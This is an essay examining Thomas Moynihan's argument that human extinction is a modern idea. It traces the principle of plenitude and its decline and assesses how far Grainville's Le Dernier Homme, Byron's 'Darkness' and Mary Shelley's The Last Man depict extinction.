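# Thomas Moynihan on "last man" literature and early imaginings of human extinction

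## What had to change before human extinction could be imagined

"Last man" literature is a group of early nineteenth-century poems, novels and plays about the final human survivor. The best-known are Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *Le Dernier Homme* (1805), Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) and Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826). Stories about the end of the world are far older, but Thomas Moynihan, a British historian of ideas, argues that these three works date from the years when the new idea of human extinction entered popular culture. By human extinction he means the permanent end of the species in a physical universe that continues without it. He argues that nobody could properly have had this idea before the eighteenth century.

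Moynihan wrote his doctoral thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019), at Oriel College, Oxford. In 2020 he set out the argument in an article for the journal *Futures*, *Existential risk and human extinction*, and at full length in a book, *X-Risk*. Its title is short for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan separates thoughts that people happened not to have from thoughts that their other beliefs ruled out, and he puts human extinction in the second group. He regards the discovery of extinction as one of the great achievements of modern thought. He told the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus that history is "the forging of an active argument for actions in the present". Asked how far to trust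 intellectual history, he recommended distrusting it about as much as moral philosophy.

### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan's main claim in the book's introduction, which Urbanomic excerpts as *Why a History of the Future?*, is that human extinction is "a comparatively novel idea". He distinguishes extinction from the apocalypses that religions have foretold for thousands of years, in which the end of the world reveals or completes a moral order.

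The word "apocalypse" comes from a Greek term for unveiling, and "doom" once meant judgement. On the Christian Judgement Day, God sorts good souls from bad, and conscious life goes on in an afterlife. However terrible the event, justice is done. Extinction would bring no justice and, according to a passage of the book that appears in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, would reveal "precisely nothing", because it would be the end of morality and meaning. Moynihan's favourite formula is that apocalypse "secures a sense of an ending" while extinction "anticipates the ending of sense".

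The contrast matters to Moynihan because human responsibility is much greater if morality exists only as long as there are beings who can act on it than if God will complete the moral order whatever people do. He told Anti-Apocalyptus that religious apocalypse and modern existential risk have no relation at all. He calls them "false friends", the linguist's term for words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning, such as the English "gift" and the German *Gift*, which means poison. Some critics think he separates the two ideas too sharply.

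But loss of religious faith would not have been enough to produce the modern idea. Some ancient writers were materialists who expected no Last Judgement, and Moynihan finds no human extinction in their work either. He attributes this to an older assumption that believers and unbelievers shared.

### The principle of plenitude

The American historian Arthur Lovejoy named this assumption the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). In its simplest form, it is the belief that whatever can happen will happen. Moynihan traces it to how ancient writers defined possibility. He told 80,000 Hours that they had a more intuitive test, under which the possible is what sometimes happens. A modern philosopher would call an event possible if its description contains no contradiction, even if the event never takes place.

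On this reasoning, if humans died out, they would have to return at some point, however long it took. Humans exist, so they are possible. If they never came back, there would be an endless stretch of time in which something possible never happened, which contradicts the premise that the possible is what sometimes happens.

A species that lived once and then vanished has still "sometimes" existed, so the definition alone allows it to stay extinct. The conclusion that lost species return also requires that possibilities never expire and keep being realised over time. Moynihan does distinguish a stronger version of the principle, in which whatever can happen will happen "reliably and recurrently", and this version does imply that lost species return.

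In *De Caelo*, Aristotle wrote that anything which always exists is "absolutely imperishable". As Moynihan reconstructs his reasoning, any species that could disappear for good would already have done so in the endless past, and since the world is still full of species, they must be imperishable. Similarly, Aristotle thought that people had probably developed each art and science as far as possible and then lost it, many times.

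Lucretius, the Roman poet of the first century BC, is a harder case because parts of his poem *De rerum natura* sound modern. He denied that the gods govern nature, thought that the world was ageing and would one day fall apart, and described creatures that no longer exist. But he regarded those creatures as monstrosities that nature had weeded out. Elsewhere he denied that there can be a "final instance of a dying kind" and insisted that other worlds hold other peoples. Moynihan argues that a reader who takes the lines about the dying world on their own will mistake Lucretius for a theorist of extinction. For Lucretius, the loss of one world's people is local, since others exist elsewhere and the loss is made up over time.

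*X-Risk* also gives plenitude a moral basis. According to *My notes on a very rational end of the world*, a reader's close transcription of the first chapter, Moynihan describes the principle as a projection of human values onto nature. He reasons that people find waste irrational, and that it would be a waste for nature to produce a species only to destroy it forever. In the later interview, he puts more weight on the definition of possibility, which has the advantage of explaining why thinkers who didn't believe in a benevolent cosmos reached the same conclusion.

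Christianity replaced the endless cycles with a history that has a beginning and an end, so its thinkers could not simply adopt the idea of eternal return. They held instead that the total goodness of creation stays constant. Augustine thought that particular things gain and lose goodness while nature as a whole remains good. Moynihan first called this outlook "indestructible value". The philosopher Toby Ord persuaded him that the name covered only half of it, since people who thought this way believed the total could neither rise nor fall. Moynihan has since tried "invariable value".

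Scientists still held this assumption in the time of the astronomer Edmond Halley. Moynihan recounts in an essay on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas* that Halley proposed that the shock of a comet could destroy every living thing on Earth, and thought such disasters had happened before the present creation. His contemporary Robert Hooke wrote of species "quite lost" to earthquakes. Yet neither man arrived at the idea of human extinction, because both took it for granted that people would reappear and fill the Earth again. Hooke even imagined a learned age before the last catastrophe.

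Copernican astronomy did not at first make human extinction easier to imagine. If the stars were suns, they presumably had planets, and any planets like the Earth presumably had inhabitants. The French naturalist Buffon, writing in the mid-eighteenth century, thought it "more worthy" to suppose rational beings everywhere than a universe empty apart from the Earth. On this view, a comet might destroy the Earth, but humanlike beings and their values would continue on other planets.

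### What weakened the principle

The first change was in logic. Around 1100 the Persian theologian al-Ghazali began to treat something as possible if it involved no contradiction, and by about 1300 Christian philosophers were doing the same. They had a religious motive, which was to be able to say that God could have made a different world. William of Ockham could even consider a world without human minds, although he and his contemporaries believed that God would never create one. The new logic let people describe permanent extinction without contradiction, but gave them no reason to expect it.

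The evidence that species could die out came from fossils. Naturalists who found shells of unknown kinds could suppose, as John Ray did around 1700, that the animals still lived somewhere under the sea. This became harder to believe once people dug up the bones of mammoths and mastodons in Siberia and America, though in the 1790s Thomas Jefferson still expected to find living mammoths in unexplored America. In that decade the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared such bones with those of living animals and showed that they belonged to extinct species. By 1800 he had identified 23 of these, and most naturalists accepted that species had died out.

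Cuvier's findings did not by themselves show that extinction was permanent. From 1830 the British geologist Charles Lyell, who knew the evidence well, still suggested that the iguanodon might reappear when the right conditions returned. Moynihan does not claim that fossils alone ended belief in plenitude. He uses Lyell as an example of someone who accepted that species had died out but did not recognize that this was final.

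The study of population led people to think of humanity as something that could die out. In *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science*, an extract adapted from *X-Risk*, Moynihan traces this study to seventeenth-century scholars who needed death rates to price annuities. They noticed regularities in the records of births and deaths, and began to treat a population as an object with a behaviour of its own. In his *Lettres persanes* of 1721, Montesquieu claimed that the world's population had been falling since antiquity and that the Earth would be an uninhabited desert within ten centuries. His figures were wrong, but Moynihan finds the calculation significant because it treated humanity as a single quantity that could reach zero. Linnaeus included the genus *Homo* in his classification of animals from 1735, and in 1754 David Hume wrote that the human species would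 die out like any other.

Mathematicians meanwhile found ways to reason about disasters that nobody had witnessed. In 1773 the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande calculated a 1 in 76,000 chance that a comet whose path crosses the Earth's orbit would collide with the Earth. Wilhelm Olbers estimated in 1810 that a comet strikes the Earth about once in 220 million years. Thomas Bayes's theorem, published in 1763, gave a rule for assigning a degree of belief before any trial and revising it as evidence comes in. Moynihan illustrates its importance with an urn that contains unknown numbers of white and black balls, where drawing a black ball means the end of humanity. Every ball drawn so far has been white, because otherwise nobody would be there to count, so past experience cannot show that the urn has no black ones. Bayes was working on a technical problem and was not thinking about extinction.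 Pierre-Simon Laplace did consider comets and noted in 1796 that a small risk accumulates over long periods, but he remained sure that civilisation would arise again after an impact.

Moynihan therefore argues that better science was not enough, and that people also had to separate facts from values. Calling an empty planet a waste is a value judgement, which has no bearing on whether the planet is empty. He credits Hume and above all Immanuel Kant, whose *Critique of Pure Reason* came out in 1781, with exposing this kind of error. Even Kant found the habit hard to break, and declared in the same work that he would bet everything he owned on the existence of life on another planet.

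The separation also had a moral consequence. If the universe has no values built into it, values depend on the creatures who hold them. Moynihan told FUTURES Podcast, in *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, that Enlightenment thinkers could see how much would end with humanity only after they came to see value as "something made". The Baron d'Holbach had already written in the 1770s that the human species would disappear irreversibly if the Earth were destroyed.

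### Four phases

Moynihan divides this history into four phases. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline adapted from the book, dates them as follows.

| Phase | Dates | Prevailing view |
|---|---|---|
| Indestructible value | Prehistory to 1600 | A world without minds is inconceivable, and whatever is lost returns |
| Cosmic nonchalance | 1600 to 1800 | Planets can perish, but humanlike beings live on elsewhere or return |
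| Cosmic loneliness | 1800 to 1950 | Much of the universe may be lifeless, and human extinction is plausible and final, though remote |
| Astronomical value | About 1950 to the present | Extinction is a pressing danger, and a vast future depends on avoiding it |

The last man works of 1805 to 1826 appeared just as cosmic loneliness was beginning. Moynihan dates the first speculations about human extinction as a natural event to the 1750s, roughly half a century earlier, so he does not credit Grainville, Byron or Shelley with inventing the idea. In his timeline, Grainville's book of 1805 is the first fiction about the last man, extinction becomes a topic of popular fiction in the 1810s, and Shelley's novel of 1826 is the first proper depiction of a catastrophe after which the rest of nature continues.

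The dates are approximate, and older beliefs lasted well into the later phases. Until the twentieth century, many scientists still assumed that humanlike beings would evolve again. But attitudes had begun to change around 1800, when astronomers were discussing whether the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter were the remains of a shattered planet. The idea disturbed the philosopher William Godwin, Mary Shelley's father, because he believed that God left no region of matter unpopulated.

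### The marks of extinction

Moynihan describes what makes extinction different from apocalypse at various points in the book, the timeline and the interviews. The list below compiles four features that recur in those sources. The name "marks of extinction" is not his.

- The end is permanent. Moynihan described extinction to Anti-Apocalyptus as "the permanent and irreversible loss of our species and its activities", in contrast to cycles of destruction and return.
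- The physical world continues. In a sentence of *X-Risk* that Hear This Idea quote, extinction means that "the wider universe continues without our species", which he says is generally not the case in apocalyptic stories.
- The end has no moral purpose. In the timeline Moynihan observes that ancient mythologies do not contain the end of the world as "a totally meaningless event".
- Something of value is lost. He told Anti-Apocalyptus that people came to see extinction as a tragedy because it would end "humanity and its values" for good.

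The last two need not occur together, since a writer who thought humanity worthless might imagine a pointless end without regretting it. Moynihan has also relaxed the fourth since the book appeared. He told 80,000 Hours that he had given humanity too much unique significance, and he now counts the interests of animals and other sentient beings as part of what is at stake.

In the same interview he names a "bundle" of ideas that closely matches the list: that the world can suffer real losses of value, that the cosmos can continue aimlessly without people, and that the human end can be meaningless. He knows of no earlier religion or mythology that contains all of them, though some contain individual elements. Some scholars read Aztec myth as teaching that the present world is the fifth and last, which would make its end permanent. But the Aztecs also believed that human sacrifice kept the cosmos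 going, so they did not see the universe as indifferent to human conduct. Moynihan acknowledges that his survey is limited because the book deals with the Western tradition and he read the Greeks in translation. His claim concerns the combination of ideas, so on his terms a story is not about human extinction just because it has a lone survivor or a lifeless Earth.

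## Grainville and Byron: the first last man and the dead sun

*Le Dernier Homme* combines a last man and a dying Earth with Adam, a divine command and a Last Judgement. Its author, Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, came from a noble French family and trained as a priest. Anna Mayer (2012), in *Die letzten Menschen am Anfang des 19. Jahrhunderts*, recounts that churchmen attacked him for sympathising with the Revolution, and that revolutionary decrees then forced him to give up the priesthood and marry. He was short of money and hoped to earn some by writing a novel. He killed himself while waiting for a publisher's answer. Mayer places his death in 1804, whereas the SF Encyclopedia's *Cousin de Grainville, Jean-Baptiste* gives 1 February 1805. His brother-in-law published the unfinished text in 1805.

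### *Le Dernier Homme*

An unnamed narrator enters a cave, where he watches a kind of pageant showing the end of humanity. In it, God releases Adam from his punishment on the condition that he find the last man, Omegarus (Omégare in French), and dissuade him from continuing the human race. Omegarus then tells much of the story himself. The soil is worn out, the sun has dimmed and people have gradually become sterile. Omegarus learns from a prophecy that he is the last fertile man, and he sets out with a companion, Idamas, to find the last fertile woman, Syderia. Idamas tells him how earlier generations tried and failed to make the remaining resources go round. Other survivors insist that the couple separate, but the two flee into the wilderness and consummate their marriage, unsure whether God has condemned it.

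Adam then reveals that the child of the union would murder both its parents, and that its descendants would fight over the last harvests. After long hesitation, Omegarus accepts that God means humanity to end, leaves Syderia and wanders alone through the ruins of Paris. At the Last Judgement, people sort themselves by their own guilt, the just to the east and the wicked to the west, and the reunited couple stand among the sinners. In a final scene without people, a spirit who represents life fights Death, loses, and destroys what is left of the Earth. The narrator wants to see God finish judging the risen dead, but he has to go back and tell the living what he has seen.

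French readers mostly ignored the book, although the writer Charles Nodier and the historian Jules Michelet later admired it. It had far more influence in England through *The Last Man, or Omegarus and Syderia, A Romance in Futurity* (1806), a pirated translation published without an author's name. The unknown translator cut or rewrote references to France, with which Britain was then at war, and the publisher passed the book off as an original work. A bibliography of 1961 still listed it as an anonymous British novel. Two scholars, Pierre Versins and Ian Clarke, eventually noticed by chance that it matched Grainville's text.

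The English version had many readers. The critic Benjamin Morgan, quoted in Aurélie Thiria-Meulemans's *Planting the Seeds of Post-Apocalyptic Fiction* (2026), cites an 1825 reviewer who said it had been going round the circulating libraries for years. Morgan counts it among the inspirations for both Byron's "Darkness" and Mary Shelley's novel. Its wide circulation makes this plausible but does not establish that Byron read it.

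Catherine Redford, a literary scholar at Oxford, traces the figure of the last man to Grainville's book, as Moynihan does in his timeline. This seems sound as a claim about a literary motif. But by Moynihan's own standard, Grainville wrote an apocalypse, in which God decides that humanity will end and the dead rise to face judgement. The end also has a moral lesson, since Omegarus repeats Adam's disobedience, which, as Mayer points out, shows that people have not improved since the Fall.

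A more modern reading is also plausible, because the sterility and exhausted soil in the novel are natural processes that have been at work for generations before Adam arrives. Mayer writes in her introduction that famine, drought and disease, rather than God, bring about the end in apocalyptic fiction of this kind. In *The World Was All Before Them*, Laura Todeschini (2025) places *Le Dernier Homme* at the moment when people could first imagine the death of the world as a natural event. On a dying planet, someone with no religious belief could also face the couple's choice about whether to have children. Todeschini reads their hesitation as a conflict between the drive to survive and the hope of a life worth living among others.

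Yet Todeschini also describes the novel's framework as "allegorical and theological", and the plot supports this description. Natural decline leaves one fertile couple, who would have produced at least one more generation if God had not sent Adam to prevent it.

The novel also mostly lacks the other marks of extinction. Human life on Earth ends permanently, but the dead live again. The physical world outlasts people only briefly, while two spirits fight over it. Omegarus has much to mourn in the ruins of Paris, but if God preserves the souls of the just, the most valuable thing in Grainville's universe is safe.

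### The summer of 1816

Byron wrote "Darkness" in 1816, when the weather had led many Europeans to fear for the sun. The cause was the eruption of Mount Tambora, on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, in April 1815. It was the most powerful eruption in recorded history, and Todeschini cites an estimate of about 71,000 deaths. It threw sulphur into the stratosphere, where it formed fine particles that spread around the globe and dimmed the sunlight. In 1816 harvests failed across Europe and North America, and famine and disease followed. In Switzerland it rained on 130 of the 183 days from April to September, according to figures from the critic Jonathan Bate that Thiria-Meulemans quotes. July there was almost five degrees Fahrenheit colder than normal.

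Europeans did not know about the link with Tambora, and many blamed the sun. That summer it had spots so large that people could see them through coloured glass. Harry Cliff (2018), in *1816*, tells how an astronomer in Bologna declared that the spots were a sign that the sun was dying and predicted that it would go out on 18 July. Riots broke out as the day approached. Austria sent troops to control the crowds, and the French government issued pamphlets explaining that sunspots were harmless. The *London Chronicle*, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Darkness (poem)*, reported "ridiculous apprehensions" about "the extinction of nature, and the end of the world".

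Some of Moynihan's best evidence that the idea of extinction was spreading comes from a different newspaper article of that year, which he describes in an essay for The Conversation (2019). The article's author listed several ways humanity might die out, among them the cooling of the globe, rising oceans and a planetary fire. The author wrote that the "probability of such a disaster is daily increasing" and ended, "Here, then, is a very rational end of the world!" Moynihan does not name the newspaper.

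The threats on the list came from natural science, not from prophecy. Buffon had argued in 1778 that the Earth would one day become permanently uninhabitable. In the 1780s a Parisian diarist imagined the planet drifting away from the sun until the cold killed everyone, then wandering through space "barren" and "depopulated". So the article is good evidence that newspaper readers could come across extinction as a scientific possibility. It is harder to tell whether its author was worried. Moynihan detects some chagrin in the last sentence, but that sentence could also be a joke mocking alarmist astronomers.

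Byron spent the summer at the Villa Diodati on Lake Geneva, where Percy Shelley and the future Mary Shelley were regular guests. Moynihan writes that storms trapped the party indoors, where they discussed humanity's long-term prospects, and that these conversations "clearly inspired" the poem. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. In the best-known story, which Redford recounts, Percy Shelley looks out over the sunlit lake and exclaims how terrible it would be to be the one survivor if the sun went out. The journalist Cyrus Redding published several versions of the story between 1847 and 1869, having heard it in 1817 from a friend he did not name. Redford thinks the account is probably not entirely accurate. The Bologna prediction is a better-documented source for a poem about a dead sun. Patrick Vincent, in *On This Day in 1816*, notes that people often connect the prediction with the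 poem.

### "Darkness"

The poem is 82 lines long and describes a dream that was "not all a dream". The sun goes out, and the stars wander through space without light. Morning comes but brings no day. People burn their homes, then whole cities and forests, in order to see. Byron calls those who live near volcanoes "happy", unaware that a volcano had caused that summer's gloom. War stops for a while and starts again once food runs out, and the starving eat each other. Dogs attack their masters, except for one that guards its master's body until it dies.

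The last two men in an enormous city are enemies. They meet at the embers of an altar where people have been burning holy objects for warmth. They blow on the ashes, see each other's faces by the flame and die of horror. After that the Earth is a "lump of death". Ships rot on a motionless sea, the tides and winds stop, and in the last line Darkness "was the Universe". Strictly speaking, the poem has two last men, but Redford gives the role to the dreamer, the only consciousness left to witness what follows their deaths.

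Moynihan argues in The Conversation that Byron worked out what would happen if our sun died, and described "the ensuing sterilisation of our biosphere". Much of the poem supports this reading. Byron gives no supernatural cause for the disaster, and the effects follow from the loss of light and heat. At the end the world is "seasonless, herbless, treeless, manless, lifeless".

Byron's dead sun also serves no moral purpose, unlike those in earlier religious poems. Thiria-Meulemans lists several from the previous century in which the sun goes dark on the Day of Judgement, including Edward Young's *A Poem on the Last Day* (1713), with its "exstinguisht Sun". Thiria-Meulemans argues that Byron reversed the usual order of events. In *Macbeth*, unnatural darkness follows the king's murder, as if the heavens were responding to the crime. In Byron's poem, the darkness comes first, for no reason, and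 then destroys people's moral sense, so the end is not a punishment for the terrible things they do.

Byron did, however, take a good deal from the Bible. In Genesis the Earth is at first "without form, and void", with darkness upon the face of the deep. Byron's world ends "void", a "chaos of hard clay" beside a still "abyss", so creation seems to run backwards. In Revelation the sun turns black, but afterwards comes a holy city that has "no need of the sun" because God lights it. Byron's Darkness has "no need" of the winds and clouds, and nothing follows it, though a reader who knew Revelation would have expected a new heaven and a new earth. I think these echoes strengthen Moynihan's view that the poem has no redemptive ending. They also make it hard to treat "Darkness" as unrelated to apocalypse, since Byron conveys the finality of the end by leaving out the new world that believers were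 waiting for.

The last line is harder to reconcile with Moynihan's idea of extinction. The critic Alexander Regier, whom Thiria-Meulemans quotes, reads the poem's final word as a pun in which darkness is the only "uni-verse", the only form of verse, that remains. He takes the poem to be about total annihilation, which would leave no physical universe to carry on without people.

The line can also be read more literally, to mean that the universe still exists but is dark everywhere. The clay, the water and the rotting ships are still there after the last two men die, and the masts go on falling. But even on this reading, nature does not carry on as before. The stars lose their light at the start of the poem, which the death of our sun would not explain, and the moon dies too. Samuel Taylor Coleridge came closer to Moynihan's idea in an 1811 notebook entry, also quoted in The Conversation,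 where he pictured the Earth without people, scorched by a comet "and still rolling on".

"Darkness" therefore clearly has two of the marks of extinction, because the end is permanent and has no moral purpose. It is doubtful whether the physical world continues in the sense that extinction requires. Byron conveys the loss of something valuable when he writes that "no love was left", and the faithful dog is a reminder of what people used to be like. Thiria-Meulemans calls the poem an elegy, and Regier observes that nobody will be left to mourn. But Byron does not mention the generations who will never live, which is the loss that matters most to modern writers on existential risk.

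The poem may seem modern partly because of its later readers. During the Cold War, people quoted it to describe a nuclear winter, and Bate has called Byron "a prophet of ecocide". Thiria-Meulemans asks whether Bate is finding something in the poem that could not have been there. She concludes that later fiction and climate change have made it impossible for a modern reader to take the poem as anything but a warning. The same caution applies to Moynihan's talk of a biosphere, since the word did not exist in 1816.

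The poem's initial effect is also unclear. Moynihan writes that it "caused a stir", but according to Redford, reviewers were baffled and readers largely forgot the poem for seven years. Interest revived after the Scottish poet Thomas Campbell published "The Last Man" in 1823. When a reprint appeared in 1825, reviewers noticed the resemblance and accused Campbell of plagiarism. He replied that Byron had taken the idea from him, after a conversation some fifteen years earlier.

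Campbell's poem also has a dying sun and a solitary survivor, but his last man is content because he is certain of going to heaven. If Redford is right, "Darkness" is better evidence that a writer could imagine extinction in 1816 than that the public took up the idea then. The last man became a popular subject later, partly through Campbell's poem, which offered Christian consolation.

### The comet and *Cain*

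Byron returned to the destruction of the world five years later. Hear This Idea quotes him, without giving a source, wondering whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet, and presents this as an early idea about defending humanity against existential risks. The remark comes from Thomas Medwin's *Conversations of Lord Byron* (1824), a record of talks at Pisa in 1821 and 1822, so the wording is Medwin's report of what Byron said.

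The context changes the meaning of Byron's comet example. He had been talking about steerable balloons and the unlimited future of steam, and went on to suggest that "wiser creatures than ourselves" had lived in earlier stages of the planet. He called modern inventions only "the shadows of what has been" and said the myths of Prometheus and the giants might be distorted memories of ancient steam engines. The comet would be coming to destroy the Earth "as it often has been and will be destroyed", and after the battle there would be "traditions of Titans again". Medwin laughed and called it an ingenious theory.

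Byron's idea that people could fight off a comet was remarkable for its time and anticipated modern plans for deflecting asteroids. But he was describing a cycle in which civilisations rise, perish and leave legends to their successors, an idea close to Hooke's. Since the cycle requires successors, this was not a theory of permanent human extinction.

Byron treats the subject more seriously in *Cain*, a verse drama he wrote in 1821. Lucifer takes Cain into "The Abyss of Space" and shows him the phantoms of beings who lived on the Earth before Adam. They were intelligent and good, far superior to Adam even in Eden, and an upheaval of the elements wiped them out. Lucifer tells Cain that he will fade from his Earth as they did from theirs. He adds that such disasters are "rare in time" but "frequent in eternity". In a note to the preface, Byron says he partly adopted Cuvier's view that the world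 had been destroyed several times before humans existed. He saw no conflict with the Bible, since nobody had found human bones in the ancient strata.

Thiria-Meulemans considers this enough to make Byron "a prophet of science-based apocalypse", and argues that he presents the end of humanity as a fact and not a punishment. *Cain* does depict a real and lasting loss of value, which the principle of plenitude ruled out. The earlier beings do not come back, and their replacements are worse.

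But Cuvier's fossils were of animals, and Byron imagined that the Earth's vanished inhabitants had been rational. Minds had therefore existed on Earth before humans and might do so again. In the ninth canto of *Don Juan*, he joked that after this world has gone the way of "all the worlds before", future beings will dig up the bones of the enormously fat George IV and put them in a museum. In "Darkness", nobody arrives to dig up the dead, so the 1816 poem is closer to Moynihan's idea of extinction than is the theory of lost worlds that Byron expounded at Pisa.

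## Mary Shelley's The Last Man: the world goes on without people

Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) leaves one man alive on an Earth where the sun still shines and other animals thrive. She wrote it after losing much of the circle that had met at the Villa Diodati. Percy Shelley died in 1822 and Byron in April 1824. In her journal that May, she called herself "the last relic of a beloved race, my companions, extinct before me". According to The Keats-Shelley Blog's *Mary Shelley's The Last Man* (2026), readers have long treated the novel as a disguised portrait of her friends.

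Shelley opens the book near Naples on 8 December 1818. The narrator and a companion explore the cave of the Sibyl, an ancient prophetess, and find leaves covered in writing. The deciphered text is the memoir of Lionel Verney, who will live at the end of the twenty-first century.

Lionel grows up poor and half wild in Cumberland. He befriends Adrian, whose father was the last king of England and abdicated in 2073. Lionel marries Adrian's sister Idris, and his own sister Perdita marries Lord Raymond, who becomes Lord Protector of the new republic and later dies in a Greek war against the Turks. Most critics see Percy Shelley in Adrian and Byron in Raymond.

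A plague then spreads across the world. Adrian takes charge in England and eventually leads the survivors, fewer than two thousand people, towards Switzerland. By the time the plague ends, almost everyone is dead. Clara, Lionel's niece, and Adrian drown in a shipwreck, and Lionel wanders alone to Rome, where he writes his history.

### The living world after the plague

Moynihan singles out Shelley's novel because nature survives humanity in it. "Our end is not the end of the world," he writes of it in his timeline. By contrast, the soil wears out along with the people in Grainville's novel, and everything dies in "Darkness." Charlotte Sussman's *Islanded in the World* (2003) also observes that nature flourishes in Shelley's future while humanity is destroyed. Food and shelter are so plentiful that Lionel has no need to work.

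Shelley also treats people as one kind of animal among others. Late in the book, Lionel tells the animals that he and they are "organized by the same laws". He says he has something more, but will call it "a defect, not an endowment" if it makes him miserable while they are happy. In *Mary Shelley's Malthusian Objections in The Last Man* (2012), Lauren Cameron points to a scene in which Lionel and his dog climb the steps of St Peter's side by side, as equals. Rigby writes in *Spreading Pestilence* that a pandemic like Shelley's reminds people that they depend on a biosphere "not designed for our exclusive benefit".

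Joseph Albernaz, in *Without Task*, notes rising seas, disrupted seasons and even disturbances of the sun in the novel. But none of this ends life on Earth. The physical world continues, which is the mark of extinction that is doubtful in Byron's poem.

Lionel finds it hard to accept that the world will go on without people. After leaving England he asks whether the seasons will change, the tides rise and the beasts graze once there is nobody to perceive them. The thought strikes him as a mockery, and he decides that "humanity is not extinct; but merely passed into other shapes". At the top of St Peter's he carves the year 2100 and calls it the "last year of the world". He is just as unsettled about humanity's successors, mocking the astronomer Merrival for speculating about creatures who will occupy "the vacated dwelling of mankind", yet elsewhere imagining "other minds" that people cannot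 see. Shelley describes a world that outlasts humanity, but her narrator keeps trying to put something in humanity's place, much as believers in plenitude did.

In a comic dialogue that the Italian poet Giacomo Leopardi wrote in 1824 and published in 1827, a sprite tells a gnome that all the people have gone. In the lines that Hear This Idea quote, "the earth doesn't feel that there is anything missing", the rivers still flow, and the sea has not dried up for want of ships. The dialogue has no last man to grieve. The sprite and the gnome notice that humanity has gone, but each is convinced that the world was made for his own kind, so Leopardi mocks their vanity as well as humanity's. His indifferent Earth is closer than Shelley's to the aimless universe that Moynihan describes.

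### Which work came first

Moynihan credits these works with several different "firsts".

| Work | Moynihan's claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grainville's novel, 1805 | First fiction about the last man | Moynihan's timeline |
| Works by Byron and the Shelleys, following the 1815 eruption | First popular fictional depictions of human extinction | The Conversation |
| Shelley's novel, 1826 | First full-length novel on human extinction | The Conversation |
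| Shelley's novel, 1826 | First proper depiction of a catastrophe after which nonhuman ecosystems continue | Moynihan's timeline |
| *The Last Man*, no author given | First novel about human extinction "in a modern sense" | 80,000 Hours interview |

The claims are compatible only if "human extinction" has a broader meaning in the claim about "popular" depictions than in the one about "proper" ones. Grainville also wrote a novel about the end of humanity, so Shelley's can be the first on the subject only if his religious ending disqualifies him. Disqualifying him is a fair application of Moynihan's standard, but the same standard makes "Darkness" a doubtful case.

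The 80,000 Hours interview doesn't name the author of *The Last Man*, which was also the title of the English translation of Grainville's book. Moynihan almost certainly means Shelley's novel, because he describes it in nearly the same words in The Conversation, and the notes to another of his interviews, on Podchaser, list "Mary Shelley - The Last Man".

Moynihan makes this claim while explaining why historians should be wary of declaring that something came first. Palaeontologists do not assume that the oldest known fossil of a species was the first animal of its kind, because the fossil record is incomplete, and he thinks historians of ideas should be equally careful. He treats *The Last Man* as an exception. Leopardi's dialogue does not affect the claim, because it is not a novel, but it is still a reason for caution. Leopardi had written about an Earth that carries on without people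 two years before Shelley's book came out, though his dialogue was published after hers.

Cameron calls *The Last Man* the first apocalyptic novel written in English and "perhaps the first secular account" of the future destruction of all humankind. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* suggests that authors of speculative fiction, including Shelley, may have been the first to express the new way of thinking fully. *A literary human extinction scenario* (Tonn and Tonn, 2009) discussed the novel in *Futures* eleven years before Moynihan's article appeared in the same journal.

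Moynihan finds an earlier threat to the species in *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein agrees to make a female companion for his creature, then destroys her because he fears their descendants might make "the very existence of the species of man" precarious. In The Conversation, Moynihan describes this as the danger that the creature could "outbreed and exterminate" humanity as a competing species. "Exterminate" is stronger than Victor's "precarious", but Victor clearly fears for the whole species.

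The passage complicates another claim by Moynihan, that the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky, writing in the 1830s and 1840s, was the first to suggest that humanity might destroy itself with its own technology. Victor fears the consequences of something a human made in a laboratory, so on a broad definition Shelley had already imagined omnicide, or human extinction caused by human action. But Odoevsky imagined people deliberately ending their own species, while Victor fears an accident. The Earth would also still have intelligent inhabitants if the creatures replaced humanity.

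Reviewers at the time called Shelley's novel "sickening" and the product of a "diseased imagination", according to TIME's *The Last Man* (2010), and it remained in the shadow of *Frankenstein* until a new edition appeared in 1965. One reason for the poor reception was that the subject no longer seemed new. The University of Sydney's *Mary Shelley's The Last Man is a prophecy of life in a global pandemic* (2020) describes it as a cliché by 1826, the year Thomas Hood published a comic ballad whose last man is a hangman. This supports Moynihan's view that the last man had entered popular culture by then. It does not show that readers had taken in the idea of a world that carries on without people, because they could understand Hood's joke without it.

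### One survivor and a prophecy

One could object that the novel isn't a story of human extinction, because Lionel is still alive at the end. Moynihan makes a similar point about films. He told FUTURES Podcast that most films supposedly about extinction show "last man scenarios" or the collapse of civilisation, and that hardly any show the world continuing after everyone is gone. Several descriptions of Shelley's plot are similarly cautious. Rigby writes of "virtual extinction", and Penn Press' *The First Last Man*, which introduces a study of the novel by Eileen Hunt, calls it "near-extinction".

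The objection is correct by definition but makes little difference to the outcome. If Lionel is the last human, the species cannot recover and will end when he dies. Whether he is the last remains uncertain. He leaves a message on a building, "Friend, come! I wait for thee!", and sometimes imagines that other survivors will read his book. He also compares himself with Robinson Crusoe, who was "far happier" because he could hope for a ship. Shelley's title implies that nobody will answer the message, though Lionel cannot know this.

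The survivor also solves a problem Moynihan raised on the podcast, which is how anyone could narrate "the end of all narration". Sussman explains that every last man story needs some device to get the tale to a reader, since its teller has no audience. Byron used a dream, Grainville a vision, and Shelley the Sibyl's leaves, which carry the memoir back to people who lived before the events.

The prophetic manuscript is an odd device for a pioneer of modern thinking about extinction. Moynihan argues that a prediction, unlike a prophecy, is designed to reveal when it is wrong, and he uses the Oracle of Delphi as an example of the older attitude to the future. Shelley's narrator credits the Sibyl with "divine intuition", but the supernatural element explains only how the manuscript reached 1818. God does not send the plague or intervene to complete it, as he does in Grainville's novel, and no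 judgement follows. Albernaz argues that the prophetic form makes the book more a warning than a prediction. On that reading the end is avoidable, which brings the novel closer to modern writing on existential risk.

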